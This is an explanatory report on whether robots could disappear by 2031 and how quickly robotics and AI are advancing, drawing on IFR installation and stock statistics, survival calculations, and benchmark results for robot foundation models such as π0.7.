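# Will robots cease to exist, and how quickly will robotics and AI develop?

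## What exactly is being forecast?

A robot is a programmable machine that acts on the physical world with some autonomy. Robots range from welding arms in car plants to vacuum cleaners that navigate a living room on their own. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought. AI can control a robot, but many robots follow a fixed program, and some AI systems, such as chatbots, have no body.

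Robots are very unlikely to disappear in the coming years, but a sharp slowdown in AI development is a real possibility. These answers are still to be tested against the evidence, and both depend heavily on how the terms are defined.

### What counts as a robot

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's worldwide association, bases its statistics on definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning. "Actuated" means that motors or other powered parts move it. Autonomy is the ability to carry out intended tasks based on the machine's current state and what it senses, without human intervention.

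Chatbots and software agents are therefore not robots, however capable they become, because they have no mechanism. ISO calls a remotely controlled arm a "robotic device" instead of a robot because it lacks the required autonomy.

The IFR does not always follow this rule. *World Robotics 2025*, its volume on service robots (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), includes some hand-operated machines, for instance in surgery and in search and rescue. It leaves out military robots, self-driving passenger vehicles and nearly all drones, so the IFR's count could fall to zero while armies still had many robots.

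ISO defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three axes of motion, for use in industrial automation. *World Robotics 2025*, the companion volume on industrial robots (Müller, 2025), defines two of these terms. A robot is "reprogrammable" if someone can change its motions without altering its hardware, and "multipurpose" if it can take on a different application with some alteration to the hardware.

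A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment. The IFR divides service robots into professional robots, which need a trained operator, and consumer robots, which anyone can use. Medical robots are a separate category. Some machines fall into two categories. For example, when a wheeled robot carries an arm, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot.

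The term "humanoid" refers to a robot's shape, whatever its use. ISO's draft revised standard, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), defines a humanoid robot as one with a body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human. Few exist so far, and IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* puts worldwide sales of full-size humanoids, those above 140 cm, at about 7,000 in 2025. According to TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026), the IFR has only recently begun to count humanoids separately, and its figure leaves out consumer and military models.

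The IFR also notes that humanoids often still need a person to control them remotely. Under a strict reading of ISO's definition, a humanoid that a person controls the whole time isn't a robot.

### Extinction, shrinkage, failure and stagnation

Robot extinction means that nobody anywhere uses or makes a robot. Owners would have to scrap or abandon some five million industrial robots, the number given in IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Households would have to give up their robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, and suppliers reported sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025 alone.

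A shrinking robot market is much more ordinary than robots ceasing to exist. Japanese factories installed 36,219 industrial robots in 2025, 19% fewer than the year before, and Mexico's installations fell for the third year running. Installations are the robots newly put to work in a year. The operational stock is the number in use, and it falls only when owners retire more robots than they install. The worldwide stock rose by 9% in 2025.

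Companies and products fail even more often. Rethink Robotics, the Boston firm that made the two-armed factory robot Baxter, closed in October 2018, but the world's stock of industrial robots more than doubled over the seven years to 2025, by the IFR's count. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) lists 944 producers of service robots. Many are still raising money or building prototypes, so steady closures among them would not be unusual.

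Capability can also stagnate without robots ceasing to exist. A welding arm that repeats the program it ran ten years ago has not improved, but it is still a robot in use, because in Müller's account "automatically controlled" requires only that the machine follow its task program. The arm would go on welding even if the best AI models stopped improving tomorrow.

If robots ceased to exist, there would be no sales, no surviving manufacturers and no further progress. But robots could survive falling sales, bankrupt manufacturers and a technical standstill, even all at once, because millions of machines would still be running and their owners might want to replace them. A standstill in AI could hurt companies that have bet on humanoids becoming smarter, and their investors would lose money, but factories would keep their welding arms.

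### Two questions with a definite answer

A forecast needs a date, a measure and a source for checking the result. Without them, two people who disagree now could both claim in 2032 to have been right.

For robots, the event to forecast is *fewer than 1,000 robots in use worldwide by the end of 2031*. Nobody could prove that the number had fallen to zero, because a working robot could be overlooked. A threshold of 1,000 is close enough to zero, given that Canada, a fairly small market, installed almost 4,000 industrial robots in 2025.

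The forecast is for the number of machines of any kind that meet the ISO definition and are at work on 31 December 2031. This number is hard to find because the most obvious source, the IFR's figure for the operational stock, is an estimate outside Japan. Müller explains that the IFR adds up the installations of the last 12 years and assumes that every robot leaves service after 12 years.

If every robot on Earth vanished on 1 January 2027, the IFR's method would still give a stock in the millions for the end of 2031, because the total would include every robot that factories had installed since 2020. Installations from 2024 to 2026 alone would contribute about 1.8 million, if 2026 matches the IFR's forecast.

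Yearly installations make a better test. If suppliers report that 1,000 or more robots were installed in 2031, then robots have almost certainly not ceased to exist. The IFR published its 2025 figures in September 2026, so the 2031 figures should arrive around September 2032. A direct survey of factories, hospitals and homes would be needed only if the reported total were below 1,000.

Other wordings would get other answers:

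- "Will installations of industrial robots fall in at least one year before 2032?" is an entirely plausible yes. Japan, Germany and South Korea, three of the five largest markets, all shrank in 2025.
- "Will humanoid robots disappear?" concerns a product that sold about 7,000 full-size units in a year, many of which, as TechCentral.ie reports, are not yet doing productive work.
- "Will any autonomous robots remain?" could turn on a law. If governments required a human at the controls of every machine, robots in ISO's sense would be extinct with every arm still bolted to the floor.
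- "Will robots ever cease to exist?" has no date, and over an unlimited future nobody can sensibly answer "very unlikely".

For AI, the event is *a sharp slowdown begins before the end of 2031*. "Sharp slowdown" needs a definition made for the purpose: frontier AI capability, meaning that of the best models, rises for two years at less than half its yearly rate over the two years before. The measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, and Epoch's published scores are the source. Write S(t) for the highest score that any model has reached by time t, in years. A sharp slowdown begins at t if

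S(t + 2) − S(t) < ½ × [S(t) − S(t − 2)]

For example, if the top score rose by 30 points in the two years before t, it would have to rise by fewer than 15 in the two years after. All three scores should come from the same edition of the index, so that a change of scale is not mistaken for a slowdown. The starting point t can fall between October 2026 and the end of 2031, so the last possible case would not be settled until the end of 2033.

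The definition can miss a large slowdown if it is gradual. If each two-year gain were 60% of the one before, gains would fall from 30 points to 18, then about 11, then about 6. None of these drops would count as sharp, because no gain is less than half the previous one. The definition can also include changes that many people wouldn't call a sharp slowdown. If progress ran at three times its usual pace for two years and then returned to normal, the return would count as one. Any cut-off produces cases like these.

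The choice of measure matters at least as much. Some quantities grow by doubling, and the natural measure for these is the doubling time, which is how long they take to double at a steady rate of growth. (The industrial robot stock would double in about eight years at its latest growth rate of 9% a year.) Suppose the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured in human working time, rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in two years, and from 16 to 32 hours in the next two. The gain in hours rises slightly, from 15 to 16, so growth measured in hours has not slowed. But the task length doubled four times in the first two years and only once in the next two, so the doubling time rose from six months to two years, which is a sharp slowdown.

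Looser wording would make the chance much higher. "Will AI improve any more slowly over the next two years than over the last two?" has about a 50% chance of a yes if the trend is steady and the measurements are a bit noisy. A yes to the stricter question "Will AI stop improving for two years?" is much less likely than a halving. "Will the AI industry slow down?" might be about investment or product launches, either of which can fall while capability keeps improving.

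### Past cases, causes and the hazard rate

A forecaster can estimate a number for either question by choosing a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class, and calculating the share in which the outcome occurred, called the base rate. In an invented example, if 2 out of 50 comparable technologies had vanished within some five-year period, the base rate would be 4%.

The base rate depends on which technologies count as "comparable". Disappearance will probably look rare if robots are grouped with other machines that people use by the million, but it will look common if they are grouped with the products of start-ups. For AI, one forecaster might choose earlier booms in the field and another might choose long-running trends in computing. Both choices are defensible, and there is no reason to expect them to give the same base rate.

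Another way to forecast is to ask what would have to happen to cause the outcome. For robots to cease to exist, manufacturers in every country would have to stop making them, owners would have to give up machines they had paid for, and nobody could restart production before the deadline. Possible causes of a slowdown in AI include a shortage of money, chips, power or data, and a deliberate decision by companies or governments.

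Reasoning from causes can account for events that have never happened before, which a count of past cases cannot. But it can easily make a forecaster overconfident, because a plausible story can still be improbable. If a story has four steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the probability that all four happen is about 6%. It is sensible to start with a base rate from past cases and adjust it only as far as the causal evidence justifies.

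Base rates often cover a different span of time from the question at hand, and the hazard rate is the tool for converting them. It is the chance that something ends in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. Call it h. The chance of lasting one year is 1 − h, and if the hazard is the same every year, the chance of lasting n years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. So the chance that the thing ends at some point within n years is

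1 − (1 − h)^n

A hazard of 10% a year gives a probability of 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, over five years. This is less than the 50% you would get by adding the yearly rates, because each year's 10% applies only to the cases that survived the previous years.

The assumption of a constant hazard is questionable. If the hazard changes, the forecaster must multiply the survival chances for each year and subtract the result from 1. The hazard clearly changes for robot extinction, because five million machines do not wear out in a year, so extinction in 2027 must be less likely than extinction in 2031. A constant hazard is a more reasonable first guess for the end of fast progress in AI, though a bottleneck expected at a known date would be a good reason to drop it.

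## How many robots are there, and how long would they last if production stopped?

Factories had about five million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to IFR figures published in September 2026. They installed over 600,000 during the year, a record and 11% more than in 2024. If production had stopped at the end of 2025, more than three million of these robots would still be in use at the end of 2031, provided they last as long as the IFR assumes.

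### Industrial and service robots

China took 59% of the new industrial robots in 2025, about 354,000, which was 20% more than in 2024. It accounted for nearly all of the world's growth. Outside China, the total was about 247,000 robots in 2024 and about 248,000 in 2025.

Within that flat total, some markets grew and others shrank. Installations in the United States rose by 12% to almost 38,500, which moved it past Japan into second place. India's rose by 15%. Brazil's rose by 38%, probably because Chinese carmakers were investing there. Installations fell by 19% in Japan, 15% in Spain, 11% in Italy, and 8% in both Germany and France.

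Robots already in use are spread more widely across countries than newly installed ones. IFR (2025) put China's share of robots in use at 43.5% at the end of 2024, followed by Japan with 9.7%, the United States and South Korea with 8.4% each, and Germany with 6.0%.

The IFR expects installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year after 2026. It sees no sign that the long-term growth in industrial robots is ending. But the IFR calls itself "the voice of the global robotics industry" in its *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* (2026), and several of its current and former officeholders are executives of robot makers such as FANUC and ABB.

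Industry interests are more likely to bias the IFR's forecasts than its counts. According to Müller, suppliers that belong to the IFR must report their figures, and the IFR checks them against data from national robot associations. The forecasts rest partly on the opinions of leading robot manufacturers, who have an interest in a growing market. A smaller problem with the counts is that some suppliers report shipments instead of installations, so a robot still in a warehouse at the end of December can count as installed.

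Service robots add to the total. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) reports that suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024. About 117,000 were for transport and logistics. Medical robots are a much smaller group, with close to 16,700 sold in 2024. These are yearly sales, so the number in use is higher because it includes older robots that still work.

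### How installations have fallen and recovered

The market for industrial robots has shrunk before, and in 2009 it nearly halved.

| Year | Industrial robots installed worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 126,700 |
| 2008 | about 113,300 |
| 2009 | about 60,000 |
| 2010 | over 118,000 |
| 2021 | about 526,000 |
| 2022 | 552,946 |
| 2023 | 541,302 |
| 2024 | 542,076 |
| 2025 | over 600,000 |

The 2005 figure comes from the *World robotics 2006 executive summary* (2007) and the 2008 figure from IFR's *World Robotics 2009* (2009). Drives & Controls' *Industrial robot sales head for a record in 2011* (2011) gives the IFR's total for 2010 and describes it as almost double the 2009 total, which implies about 60,000 for 2009. The exact figures for 2022 to 2024 are in IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). The 2021 figure is less certain because it comes from a secondary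 website, Inzonex's *Industrial robot installations worldwide*, which credits the IFR, but it fits the IFR's statement that installations first passed half a million that year.

Robot sales fell in 2009 during the worldwide economic crisis. A year later they were above their 2008 level, but sales in both 2008 and 2010 were below the 2005 peak. The IFR expected a record of about 140,000 robots in 2011, which would put sales back above that peak after about six years.

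The IFR's later stock figures indicate that installations in 2012 were well above the 2005 level. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, but the stock grew by only about 381,000. The difference, about 161,000, is roughly the number that the IFR wrote off as too old that year. Under its 12-year rule, those robots dated from 2012.

The fall after 2022 was far milder. Installations dropped by 2% in 2023, barely changed in 2024 and passed the 2022 record in 2025. In individual countries, installations can stagnate for longer. South Korea has installed around 31,000 robots a year since 2019, with no clear trend.

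Even a slump like that of 2009 would not necessarily reduce the number of robots in use. By the IFR's method, the stock shrinks only if factories install fewer robots than they did 12 years earlier. The robots due to leave the count in 2026 are those installed in 2014. There were fewer than 271,000 of them, since the IFR describes the 542,000 installed in 2024 as more than double the number ten years earlier. If installations had halved in 2026, from 600,000 to 300,000, the stock would still have grown a little.

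This margin will shrink, though. Robots installed in 2021 are due to drop out of the count in 2033, and factories will then have to install more than half a million a year to keep the stock from falling.

The stock of robots was 923,000 at the end of 2005. Over the next two decades, which included the crash of 2009, it grew by an average of almost 9% a year, about the same rate as in 2025.

### Humanoid robots

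Humanoids are much harder to count. Four organisations published totals for the first half of 2026, and the highest is more than twice the lowest:

- Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm whose data GDN Online (2026) reports, counted about 19,100 shipments worldwide.
- Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 worldwide.
- China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, an industry body, claims more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews (2026).
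- A Chinese industry group's report, presented at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, gives more than 40,000 for China alone and says that this was 97% of the global total. The source is 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

The group behind the highest figure did not disclose how it counted, so any explanation of the gap is partly guesswork. One likely reason is disagreement about what a humanoid is. AgiBot, the largest maker by Counterpoint's count, sells a series of robots with a human-like upper body on wheels. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that AgiBot's rival Unitree argues a robot on wheels is not a humanoid. Counterpoint counts AgiBot's wheeled robots too, so including wheeled robots can't by itself explain why the two Chinese totals are so much higher than Counterpoint's.

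Small manufacturers may explain more of the disagreement between counts. For all of 2025, the alliance's total for Chinese makers was about 20,000 humanoid robots, as reported by CNMRA, while the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 worldwide, according to Fortune (2026). Both credit AgiBot and Unitree with more than 5,000 each, so the disagreement is about the other manufacturers. The alliance reports that the Chinese company Leju shipped more than 2,000, but Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), which also gives a world total of about 13,000, lists Leju among the companies that shipped between 150 and 500.

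The two lowest counts differ for another reason, which is mostly that they include different numbers of robots from AgiBot and Unitree. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global counted about 8,400 robots from AgiBot and 5,900 from Unitree. Counterpoint counted about 9,700 and just over 7,000, which explains roughly 2,400 of the 2,900 robots separating the totals.

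Shipment figures also depend on when a robot counts as shipped. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold, according to 廖, who cites the company's listing prospectus. Those numbers differ by less than 10%, so the choice matters little for an established maker. It could matter more for a company whose robots are mostly prototypes or on trial with customers. The bank Morgan Stanley leaves such machines out of its forecasts for China, along with robots that makers use themselves, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

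The counts agree much more closely on growth. Smart Analytics Global puts shipments at 5,100 in the first half of 2025 and 19,100 a year later, and Counterpoint reports an increase of nearly 300%. Both are almost fourfold increases.

Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026, bringing its total for the first nine months to over 38,000, according to a report on its release by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч*, 2026). In August, Counterpoint had projected more than 50,000 for the full year.

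If every humanoid maker closed, the number of robots in the world would hardly change. Even 50,000 humanoids would equal only about 8% of the 655,000 industrial robots that the IFR expects factories to install in 2026, and about 1% of the industrial robots already in use. According to Counterpoint, most humanoids still go to entertainment, research and data collection rather than factories.

### If all production stopped

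If every maker of industrial robots had shut down for good on 31 December 2025, the number of robots still in use in later years would depend on when the existing ones were installed and how long they last.

The IFR counts a robot as in use at the end of the year it was installed and at the end of each of the next 11 years. At the end of 2030, five years after the shutdown, only robots installed from 2019 to 2025 would still be counted. At the end of 2035, only those installed in 2024 and 2025 would be.

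Factories installed 542,076 robots in 2024 and, if the 11% rise is exact, about 602,000 in 2025. These add up to the ten-year figure of about 1.14 million, or 23% of the original five million.

The five-year figure counts the robots installed from 2019 to 2025. Installations from 2021 to 2025 total about 2.76 million, and the stock helps narrow down the number for 2019 and 2020. At the end of 2024 the stock was 4,663,773 robots, which covers installations from 2013 to 2024. Subtracting those from 2021 to 2024 leaves about 2.5 million for 2013 to 2020, an average of some 313,000 a year. Because the market grew over that period, installations in 2019 and 2020 were very probably above that average, and both were below half a million. Between 3.4 and 3.8 million robots would therefore remain after five years, around 70% of the stock.

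These results are approximate, partly because Japan's robot association calculates the Japanese stock in its own way. The assumed service life adds much more uncertainty. Müller cites a pilot study from 2000, in which the IFR and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe asked major manufacturers how long robots last. It suggested that 12 years might be too low and that the average could be closer to 15.

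Other evidence suggests shorter lives. German tax rules spread the cost of a robot over five or six years, and American rules over five. Müller thinks these periods are probably too short because owners can refurbish old robots, but he expects cheap robots, which have recently become more common, to last less than five years.

The same calculation with other service lives gives the following numbers of robots still in use:

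| Service life | End of 2030 | End of 2031 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | over 4.3 million | over 4.0 million | 2.8 million |
| 12 years (IFR) | 3.4–3.8 million | 3.1–3.3 million | 1.1 million |
| 8 years | 1.7 million | 1.1 million | 0 |
| 5 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2031 column matters most because the forecast's threshold of 1,000 robots applies to the end of that year. More than a million robots would remain if they last eight years, but none would remain if they last five. The second result looks like a serious problem for the claim that robots can't disappear quickly.

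The zeros come from assuming that every robot stops working at the same age. Some fail early and others run for decades. A five-year life would also mean that today's stock is only about 2.8 million, because every robot installed before 2021 would already have stopped working.

A constant hazard rate h avoids the sudden drop. After n years the number left is

5,000,000 × (1 − h)^n

If robots last five years on average, about 20% of those remaining would go out of service each year. That would leave 1.6 million robots after five years, 1.3 million at the end of 2031 and about 540,000 after ten years. If they last 12 years on average, about 8.3% would go out of service each year, leaving 3.2 million after five years, 3.0 million at the end of 2031 and 2.1 million after ten years.

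A constant hazard, by contrast, keeps too many very old robots in service, because old machines break down more often than new ones. At 20% a year, the number would take 39 years to fall below 1,000, which is hard to believe for machines that last five years on average. The actual decline should fall somewhere between the sudden drop and this long tail. With the lifespan of a typical industrial robot, both methods leave millions in use at the end of 2031.

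The real stock of robots would also last longer than calculated, because production did not stop in 2025. Robots installed since then would be at most five years old at the end of 2031.

### What the calculation leaves out

The supply of spare parts could shorten or extend the robots' working lives. If the makers of motors, gearboxes and control units also stopped work, a small fault could put a robot out of use for good, but owners could take parts from broken robots to repair others. The IFR's 12-year figure applies to owners who can buy a replacement, and many of them probably scrap working robots because a newer model is faster or cheaper to run. If no newer models were available, owners would have a strong reason to keep their old robots running.

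A robot can also stand idle without being broken. If a car plant closes, its welding arms stop working but stay in the IFR's count. A deep, lasting depression could therefore reduce the number of robots at work much faster than wear alone, but that number would fall below 1,000 only if factories closed almost everywhere.

The calculation also ignores destruction by war or natural disaster. Robots are concentrated in a few countries, so a war could destroy a large share of them. But even if China had lost all its robots at the end of 2024, about 2.6 million would have remained elsewhere.

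Service robots are missing too, although the forecast covers all kinds of robots. If 1% of the professional service robots shipped in 2025 were still working at the end of 2031, that would be about 2,500 machines, more than twice the threshold. That figure excludes robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers.

Of the factors left out here, governments forcing owners to give up working robots could change the answer most. For the number of industrial robots to fall from five million at the end of 2025 to fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2031, owners would have to retire about 76% of the remaining robots every year. Under the IFR's rule, fewer than 4% left service in 2024. Wear could not plausibly raise the rate that much, so people would have to remove robots deliberately.

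## How quickly are robots becoming more capable?

Since 2024, robots have become much better at working with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar rooms, but nobody can yet reliably measure how much they improve each year. In their makers' own tests, the best models often complete familiar tasks in more than 90% of attempts. Independent testers have found much lower success rates, and robots are usually still several times slower than people.

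### From fixed programs to learned movements

A conventional factory arm moves in order through a list of positions that an engineer has set in advance. It can repeat this all day, provided the factory delivers every part to the same place at the same angle. If a part arrives a few centimetres out of place, the gripper misses it, unless someone has added a sensor and programmed a response.

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on varied data to control robots across many tasks. It uses camera images to determine where an object is and how to reach it, without anyone programming the individual movements. Epoch AI describes such models as the default for robot manipulation (handling objects).

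One of them is π0.7, made by the company Physical Intelligence. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it controls a robot:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply current images and frames from the past few seconds. The robot also reports the positions of its joints.
2. A person gives an instruction such as "clean the kitchen". A second model of the same design breaks it into short steps, such as "open the fridge door".
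3. An image generator can add pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, for instance with the fridge door open. It makes new pictures every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes.
4. The largest part of π0.7, which started out as Google's image-and-text model Gemma 3, processes all of this. A smaller part then takes random numbers and refines them, in five passes, into a sequence of 50 movement commands.
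5. A simple controller moves the joints. On most of the company's robots, 50 commands cover one second, but the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before it switches to a new sequence based on fresh images.

The robot corrects its course two or three times a second, so it can react if a towel slips or someone moves a cup.

Most of the training is imitation. People operate robots by remote control while a computer records images and movements, and the model learns to predict the movements from the images. Physical Intelligence also uses videos of people doing tasks with their own hands, and pictures and text from the web. According to Epoch AI, Skild AI trains on simulations of many kinds of robot, and 1X derives movements from a model that generates video.

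π0.7 also learned from robots' failed attempts, which would normally teach a model bad habits. To prevent this, the company labels recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is at work, its prompt asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues checked whether the labels help by training eight models on laundry recordings, half of them with labels and half without. As they added worse recordings, the models without labels sometimes got worse, while the models with labels kept improving. This could speed up progress, because robots produce failed attempts whenever they work, whereas every demonstration takes up a person's time.

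Imitation alone rarely makes a robot better than the people it copies. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) therefore let an earlier model practise. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learned to estimate how many steps remained until success. If an action brought success closer by more than a set threshold, the system labelled it as good. The model then trained on both good and bad actions, and when deployed it was instructed to produce only good ones.

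### What tests on real robots have found

Amin and colleagues tested the model after practice on making espresso, assembling cardboard boxes and folding laundry. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished within the time limit, which was 200 seconds for a double espresso and 600 for a box. The robot succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at everything except the hardest laundry, button-up shirts. On those shirts and on espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

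Each of those results came from a version of the model specialised for one job. Five months later, π0.7, a single general model, matched them.

The company's success rates are lower for unfamiliar tasks. Ai and colleagues report rates of 60–80% for tasks that were not in the training data or were new to the robot performing them. They also tested π0.7 on 14 series of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to the model, and it followed far more of the instructions than its predecessors did.

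One experiment compared π0.7 with people at folding a T-shirt using two heavy industrial arms. No one had ever recorded laundry folding on that type of robot. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts. Ten expert operators controlled the same arms remotely, with three attempts each and no practice, and succeeded in 80.6%. This does not mean that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand. The human figure is also imprecise, because with only 30 attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. Ai and colleagues don't report how many attempts the robot made.

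It is also hard to know which tasks are new to a model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that had to put a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company had collected no demonstrations of this, but a search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related material from another laboratory's robot. Given only a one-line instruction, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step.

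The wording of a robot's instructions can greatly affect how often it succeeds. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*, a researcher at the company recalls an early air-fryer experiment with a success rate of 5%. After half an hour spent improving the instructions, the rate rose to 95% with no change to the robot.

Robots do worse in tests run by outsiders. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 30 tasks on or around a table, using ten robot arms that anyone can control over the internet. Developers receive up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task, so none of the tasks is unfamiliar. The best model, π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had released that April, completed 42.67% of its attempts, a figure consistent with ten attempts at each task. A version trained to handle many tasks completed only 17.67%, but college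 volunteers trained that version and might not have achieved the best performance it was capable of.

Part of the gap between 43% and 90% arises because π0.5 is older than the models with the higher scores. The choice of tasks must matter too. A company tests its model on robots its staff know well and on tasks it has picked, and it has good reason to publish the tasks on which the model succeeds.

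Testers can also influence results without meaning to. Yakefu and colleagues saw one model's success rate on one task go from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same props. Testers who had built the model got better results than others because they learned where to place a box so that the robot was likely to succeed. RoboChallenge now shows testers a reference photo over the live camera image, and they move the objects until the two match.

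Robots also perform worse in unfamiliar settings in independent tests. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) covers seven models and more than 800 runs of 90 seconds each. A small model called ACT succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts (18%) in familiar settings and 3 of 40 (8%) in unfamiliar ones. With so few successes, the size of the drop is very uncertain. ACT is also much less capable than the newest models.

Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but argues that speed isn't the main obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. The longer day makes up for only part of the difference. In 20 hours, a robot that is 3 times slower does as much as a person does in 6.7 hours, which is most of a working day, and one that is 10 times slower does as much as a person does in 2 hours. Slowness matters less in a home, because the owner may be out while the robot tidies up.

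The PhAIL benchmark measures speed directly, scoring models by their throughput relative to a human (Arkhangelskiy, 2026, *PhAIL*). According to *Introducing PhAIL*, four models each controlled the same arm for hundreds of runs, moving items from one box to another, and the person at the robot didn't know which model was running. Smith, in *PhAIL*, a news item written with AI, reports that the best model reached 5% of human throughput and needed help every four minutes. This is a weak source for such a striking number, but if the figure is right, the robot was 20 times slower than a person, or half the slowest speed in Epoch AI's range.

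### Why no yearly rate is available

To measure a yearly rate of improvement, researchers would have to test each year's best models on the same tasks under the same conditions. They have come closer to this with language models than with robots.

RoboChallenge allows a rough estimate of the rate of improvement because the team also tested π0, the predecessor of π0.5. π0 succeeded in 28.33% of its attempts. The success rate rose by about 14 percentage points between π0, which Physical Intelligence released in October 2024, and π0.5, which it released less than six months later, in April 2025. That is roughly 30 points a year. If that rate continued, a model released in the spring of 2027 would succeed in every attempt.

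That forecast is unreliable because it extends a line through two models from one company on one set of tasks, and progress usually gets harder as the success rate approaches 100%. The measured difference between the two models also has a margin of error, and the margin is larger in comparisons based on fewer attempts. Arkhangelskiy notes that robot tests usually involve no more than 25 attempts per condition and are almost always reported without confidence intervals. If a robot succeeds in 20 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 61% or as high as 91%.

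Other benchmarks don't solve this. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators in many places compare robot models in pairs. These comparisons rank the models but don't measure how much useful work the best one can do.

The remaining evidence is a list of things that robots could not do before. In early 2025, a robot tidying a room it had never seen was news, and *π0.5* (2025) reports tests in three real homes. By November of that year, robots could improve through practice. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced a form of memory for tasks longer than ten minutes, and in April it introduced a general model that matched specialized models. That is a lot for one company in a year, and it shows no sign of a standstill. But the company chose what to announce, and the list can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

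### Why 99% isn't enough

A success rate that sounds excellent for one movement can be poor for a whole job. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is

p^n

With 50 steps and 99% success on each, the chance is 0.99^50, or about 61%. With 99.9% it is about 95%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
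| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

This could help explain why a model called DreamZero did many steps correctly but rarely completed a whole task in *X2Real* (2026), a set of tests in simulation. Even in familiar settings, it earned 34.21 points for partial progress but completed only 4.85% of its tasks.

The formula underestimates the success rate of robots that notice their mistakes and try again. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of success and the robot gets a second try whenever it fails. If the tries are independent, both fail only once in 10,000 times, and the robot's chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to 99.5%. A second try works for a towel that slipped out of the gripper, but not for a glass that shattered on the floor. If the robot failed because it misjudged the object, it may well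 make the same mistake again.

Repeating a task has the same effect as lengthening it. A robot that packs 165 items an hour and succeeds 99% of the time makes a mistake about every 36 minutes. At 99.9%, it makes one about every six hours. A robot at 99% needs somebody nearby, while one person could look after a whole row of robots at 99.9%.

High reliability is also slow to prove. A robot that succeeds 25 times in a row could still have a true success rate as low as 89%. Testers would need about 3,000 consecutive successes to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99.9%. Most published tests are far too small to show whether a robot is ready for unsupervised work.

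### Brains, hands or data?

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others pointed out that it was fairly easy to make computers play board games or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how difficult they are.

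The paradox describes which abilities are hard for robots, but those abilities may still be within reach. Physical Intelligence named the paradox in the title of a December 2025 post about a set of difficult challenges its robots had managed after extra training. These included making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out.

Researchers disagree about what is holding robots back now. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of the research organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems could keep themselves running, and expand, without any human help. Robots would have to do all the mining, building and repairs. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years.

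Much of their disagreement is about hardware. Cotra thinks the main reason today's humanoid robots aren't very useful is that the software controlling them isn't good enough. If she is right, robots could improve about as fast as AI does, and companies could upgrade machines they have already built.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious obstacle in themselves. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, which is why dancing is easier for a robot than picking something up without crushing it. He is even more concerned about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

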